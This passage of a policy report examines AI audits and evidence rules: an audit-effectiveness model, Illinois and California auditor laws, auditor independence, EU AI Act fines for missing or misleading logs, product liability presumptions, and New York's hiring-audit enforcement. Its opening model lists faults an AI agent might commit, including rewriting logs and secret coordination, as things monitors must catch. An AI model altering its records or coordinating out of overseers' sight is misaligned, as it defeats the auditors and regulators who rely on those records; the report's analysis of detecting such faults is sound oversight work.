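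For the outside firm with different components, they assume that only five of the 100 faults escape both sides for a shared reason. The firm's tools catch about 86 of the 100, and the firm reports 90% of those, or 77. The chance that the firm reports a fault rises to 90% for two of the faults, because simple matching software always catches the duplicate invoice and the tamper-evident log always exposes the rewrite, so the only remaining risk is that the firm doesn't report them.

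The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the share of misses with a common cause varies between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate varies between 40% and 80%. If using several suppliers' models helps less than assumed, the outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The internal team's two zeros come from a separate assumption that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of a rewrite or secret coordination. The model also leaves out false findings and anything the human auditors would notice for themselves.

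The internal team that doesn't share the agent's model does better on three of the four faults than the outside firm that does. An employer that hires an outside firm should therefore also ask what software the firm uses, although nobody has yet tested how much this matters in real audits.

The same results show a weakness in using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. The internal team with different components gets an overall grade of 1 but finds and reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault, while an audit graded 2 on every scale finds as little as 45.8% of some types. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also propose a study that would plant faults in real agents, so that measured values could replace the assumed ones. Certisyn, the only company known to have applied the scheme, graded itself.

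### Illinois and California

Three state laws from 2026 deal with who may audit AI companies and on what terms. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits.

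| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 | California: AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit from 2028 | Creates a state designation for expert auditors, which nobody has to use | Requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029 |
| **Who pays the auditor** | The developer, but never according to the result | The assessed company may pay market rates, but never according to the result | The audited company may pay reasonable fees |
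| **Guaranteed access** | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | None | None, but the auditor must report any important gaps in access |
| **What the public sees** | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The state's criteria for auditors | The auditor's details and methods, but not the audit report |
| **Who supervises the auditor** | No dedicated body | The state's Government Operations Agency, which can suspend or end a designation | The same agency, which can remove an auditor from the register |

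The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls, any significant departures from the rules, the methods used, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy, so its officials may know less than the auditor about a serious problem.

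The audit covers the section of the Act that requires a developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. If the framework is vague about monitoring, the developer could pass the audit while doing very little of it. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every serious incident to the state.

The Act requires auditors to have relevant expertise and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". It creates no body to decide who is competent or to remove an auditor who does poor work.

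California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The bill's text on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements and designation criteria. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

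Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to disclose what it found at the companies it assessed. Those companies take part voluntarily. They have some reason to do so, because if someone later sues over harm, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant evidence.

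The second bill, AB 1405, will make registration compulsory for anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law. According to the text published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), auditors may not assess their own work or accept an engagement in which a financial or business interest would impair their judgment. They must keep their supporting evidence for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which must let auditors contest their removal before it takes effect. If an accountant breaks the rules, the agency refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy.

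The rules restrict moves from company to auditor more than moves the other way. A person who held a relevant post at a company can't audit that work for 12 months after leaving. The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during an audit, but not afterwards. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start work at the company days later, provided that nobody had discussed the job before the audit ended. An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions.

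Illinois has required audits without setting up supervision of the auditors, while California has done roughly the opposite. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that California had enacted no independent audit requirement for AI systems as of July 2026. It also describes a draft federal bill that would both require audits and supervise the auditors. A federal centre would license auditors, receive their findings and discipline those who broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to give a licensed auditor access to unredacted records and staff twice a year.

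### Whether state rules will conflict

Companies that operate nationally object that each state may ask for something different, and Levi and colleagues describe the laws as an "emerging patchwork". Some requirements do differ, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. Illinois gives developers 72 hours once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days.

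The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that they share nearly identical definitions, and that OpenAI has endorsed building national rules through similar state laws. Where deadlines differ, a developer can comply with all three laws by meeting the shortest one.

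Several incompatible yearly audits would be a more serious burden, but of these three states only Illinois requires a yearly audit. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audit and reporting rules, developers could meet the Illinois requirements by complying with the federal law. In California, the agency must try to let companies reuse audits prepared for similar requirements. For now, fragmentation is a reason to make new audit laws compatible with the Illinois one, but only a weak reason to have no audits.

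### Too few auditors, and the cost of supervising them

The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacks agreed procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. A law that forces companies to hire auditors before enough competent ones exist could give official status to worthless reports.

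Illinois reduces this risk by applying its requirement only to the largest developers and starting in 2028. A firm deciding whether to train auditors now knows that it will have customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, so at least two companies that build frontier models think the requirement is workable. But developers could still hire an incompetent auditor, because Illinois has no official who could stop such a firm from taking the work.

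The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of the scheme. If the estimate still held and 50 auditors split the whole cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford that, but many small specialists could not, which would worsen the shortage of auditors. The state could avoid this by basing fees on auditors' income or paying part of the cost itself.

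BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, opposed the bill. A $2 million audit would cost a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue less than 0.4% of that revenue. The same audit would be out of proportion for a small company with one low-risk program, so it makes sense to limit compulsory audits to systems that could do serious harm.

### Keeping the auditor independent of whoever pays

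None of the three laws stops the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still lose future work. Suppose an auditor charges the company €100,000 a year and hopes to keep the contract for five more. If a harsh report makes the company 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, the report costs the auditor an expected €200,000 in future fees, even though this year's fee stays the same.

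Under the usual arrangement, an auditor still has a reputation to protect, and a company can't easily buy its silence if the auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. These safeguards work best when other people can discover a bad audit. Rejected applicants rarely can, so the screening program's auditor risks little by being lenient.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, replacing an auditor that the company pays with one that a regulator appoints raises the reporting rate from 90% to 100%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose both numbers, so the model can't establish how seriously company-paid auditors underreport. If those auditors actually reported only half of what they found, the change would matter far more.

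Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. If 200 employers that used the screening program contributed equally to a pool, losing one would cost the auditor 0.5% of its income from that work. But all 200 might prefer a lenient report, so someone outside the group should choose the auditor.

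An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator has the least reason to please the company. But the regulator needs a budget and enough knowledge to choose well, and political pressure could replace commercial pressure. Industry can also influence the rules auditors follow. Under SB 813, the working groups that help develop California's criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Their technical knowledge is useful, but the state should publish who proposed each criterion.

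The AI Act doesn't require the employer to hire an outside auditor for its weekly comparison, so the employer will probably choose and pay one itself. It can remove much of the pressure on the auditor to please it by having its board, not the head of recruitment, appoint the auditor for one non-renewable three-year term. A new auditor then has to learn the system every three years, but the auditor can't lose a renewal by reporting problems. The contract should let the auditor choose its own samples and tools, and report serious findings to the regulator without the employer's permission. It should also bar the auditor's staff from taking jobs with the employer or the provider for a year after the contract ends.

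## Attaching consequences to missing or false evidence

Suppose an independent auditor reports that the employer has no weekly comparisons for April and May. If the employer pays less for the missing comparisons than for whatever they would have revealed, its managers will learn that keeping incomplete records saves money.

### Why a thin record can be cheaper

Suppose the screening program marked down one group for months and the employer failed to act. The following figures are assumptions:

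- A regulator has a 10% chance of investigating the employer.
- The fine for failing to monitor the program is €10 million.
- The regulator would prove the failure 90% of the time with a full log, but only 20% of the time without one.
- The fine for not having the log is €1 million.

With a full log, the employer's expected fine is 10% × 90% × €10 million, or €900,000. Without one, it is 10% × (20% × €10 million + €1 million), or €300,000, which leaves the employer €600,000 better off.

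The fine for the missing log would have to reach €7 million to remove this advantage. Losing the log lowers the chance of proof by 70 percentage points, and 70% of €10 million is €7 million. Investigating more often doesn't reduce that figure, because it raises both expected fines in the same proportion.

Detecting gaps automatically would help more. If the outside witness told the regulator about every missing root, the employer might face an 80% chance of a fine for the gap, with or without an investigation. A fine of €875,000 would then be enough. The law could also presume that a missing log would have proved the failure, so the employer would gain nothing by losing it.

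An employer has less to gain from a missing log if it doesn't know what the log would show. If it thinks the chance of a serious failure is only 20%, a €1.4 million fine for a missing log is enough to deter it. Employers are most tempted to delete logs after somebody has discovered a fault, so regulators should punish deletions after a complaint more heavily than a log that was poor from the start.

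### What regulators can demand under the AI Act

Article 21 of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires a provider to give a regulator the documents needed to show that its system complies. The provider must also give access to the logs it controls. The regulator must give reasons for either request.

Article 21 doesn't mention deployers, but Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to them. A regulator can therefore demand documents from the employer and inspect without warning. It also has full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the program.

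If the documents don't settle whether the program broke the law, Article 77 lets a public body that protects fundamental rights ask the regulator to have the program tested. The test could show that the program discriminates now, though not necessarily that it did so in April.

### Fines for missing and misleading evidence

Article 99 sets maximum fines, and national authorities decide the amount in each case. For large companies, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

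| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for an employer with €1 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to monitor the program | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| Failing to keep logs | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| Giving a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million |

The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies, and now also to slightly larger "small mid-caps". These fines cannot apply to the employer's monitoring and logging duties until those duties start in December 2027.

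Under the Act, a missing log can draw as large a fine as a failure to monitor, which in principle avoids the problem in the example. But an authority may still treat the missing log as a minor paperwork fault. When setting the fine, it should consider any losses the company avoided through the breach, as Article 99 requires.

The maximum fine for misleading information is too low to deter lying. Suppose an employer that tells the truth has a 90% chance of a €30 million fine, an expected cost of €27 million. If an altered log cuts that chance to 50%, and the regulator discovers the alteration whenever it proves the breach, the employer faces a 50% chance of paying both fines, which total €40 million. Its expected cost is then €20 million, so lying is cheaper. National criminal law on forgery may add a stronger deterrent.

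The rules for the AI Office have a similar weakness. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. It can fine a company 3% of turnover for ignoring a formal order for information, but only 1% for giving a misleading answer. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company answers correctly and completely. For a company with €1 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €137,000 a day.

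### Reporting deadlines and orders to stop

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the regulator. The 2026 amendment did not change the deadlines:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must report before these deadlines if it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the screening program could count as one. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider and then the regulator.

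The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. An employer that doesn't compare selection rates may never become aware of discrimination, and so never have to report it. The reporting duty therefore works only if regulators also punish failures to monitor.

Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the regulator before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should therefore save an exact copy of program 3.3 before trying a repair.

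A regulator can restrict or withdraw a product as well as fine its maker. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the regulator can first give the company up to 15 working days to correct it. Article 83 lists missing technical documentation as a breach in itself, but does not list missing logs. If the provider doesn't supply the documentation, the regulator can block sales.

The threat of losing a certificate from a notified body is serious for a maker of face recognition systems that needs one to sell them, but it doesn't apply to the provider of the screening program, which has no such certificate.

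### When a court must presume a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, including software. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too large a dose. A claim would go through these steps:

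1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's log, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the pump was defective.
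4. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

The patient must still prove the injury and show that the defect caused it. The court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

According to the Directive's recitals, which set out its purpose, courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function required by law. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act's logging requirement starts only in August 2028.

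A manufacturer could still benefit from having few records, because it has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If it lawfully deleted the pump's log after six months, it could argue that it has nothing to disclose, even though patients can generally bring claims for ten years after the product goes on the market. The presumption about logging functions may not help the patient, since the pump had one. The patient would then have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases or on national rules about destroyed evidence.

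The Directive offers rejected job applicants very little. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. According to the recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. The Directive also makes manufacturers liable, whereas the applicant's complaint is mainly against the employer.

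Discrimination law is more useful to the applicant. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. If those facts are strong enough, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, which is hard without a log.

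The Directive's effect also depends on national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that three of the 27 member states had written the Directive into their own law and twelve had draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

### New York's hiring law: a duty with weak enforcement

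Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use a covered hiring tool without publishing the results of the tool's yearly bias audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no published audit might be in breach, using an exempt tool or using no tool at all.

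Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and this gives employers with poor results a reason to provide little evidence.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the city's own agency had found one. Some of the 17 might not turn out to be actual breaches, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

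The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's press release, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them and so have no reason to complain, which made the employers that disclosed the least the hardest to catch.

The city can fine a company up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. A year of daily use could therefore lead to about $546,000 in fines. But if the city detects only about one breach in 17, the expected total is around $32,000, even for a company it has already chosen to review. Detecting half of the breaches would increase that total more than doubling the fine would.

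The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. It should also require every large employer to sign a yearly declaration stating whether it uses a covered tool. Failing to file would then be a breach that a clerk could detect, and a false declaration would be evidence against the employer.

The EU is in a somewhat better position because providers must enter recruitment systems in an EU database, even if they claim an exemption from the high-risk rules, and regulators can fine those that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. A regulator can therefore find out that the screening program exists. But private employers don't have to register their use of it, so the regulator would need the provider's customer list to find out which employers use it.

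Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Because the ban covers discriminatory results, it applies whether or not the employer has an audit, but proving a breach still requires records.

### Protecting people who report faults

Heavy penalties can also make records worse. If every alert might become evidence for a €30 million fine, the head of recruitment may discuss alerts by telephone and type only "resolved" in the log. The analytics team may stop looking for problems that nobody has asked about, which are often the ones the employer most needs to find.

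Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar difficulty for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional breach within ten days, the FAA generally waives the fine or licence suspension, even if it learns of the breach from another source. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate breaches or pilots with a recent violation. EU aviation law similarly protects staff who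 report safety problems, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

The American system has collected well over a million reports, so pilots evidently trust it. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

The AI Act only partly encourages people and companies to disclose problems. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Under Article 99, authorities must consider whether a company reported its own breach and how well it cooperated, but the company can't know in advance how much this will reduce the fine. Article 73 helps by letting a company send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

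Protected reporting can't replace the log. Aircraft carry flight recorders, so investigators have evidence even when a pilot reports nothing. A regulator should likewise insist on automatic records and be lenient towards people who promptly explain what went wrong. For the screening program, that might mean:

| What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An outage loses 60 entries, and the employer reports it within ten days | No fine, but the employer must recover what it can |
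| The auditor finds the same gap, which the employer had noticed and not reported | A fine larger than the employer could have saved by staying silent |
| The weekly comparison did not run for two months | The regulator presumes that the program treated applicants unfairly unless the employer proves otherwise |
| Somebody alters or deletes entries after a complaint | A fine above the maximum for the original breach, and possible prosecution |

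The presumption in the third row would need new legislation, because the AI Act doesn't treat missing records as proof of what they would have shown. The presumption should be rebuttable with other evidence, such as the provider's copies of the scores. The protection in the first row should cover only the fine. Applicants whom the program wrongly rejected during the outage should still be able to claim compensation, and the employer should have to reconsider their applications.
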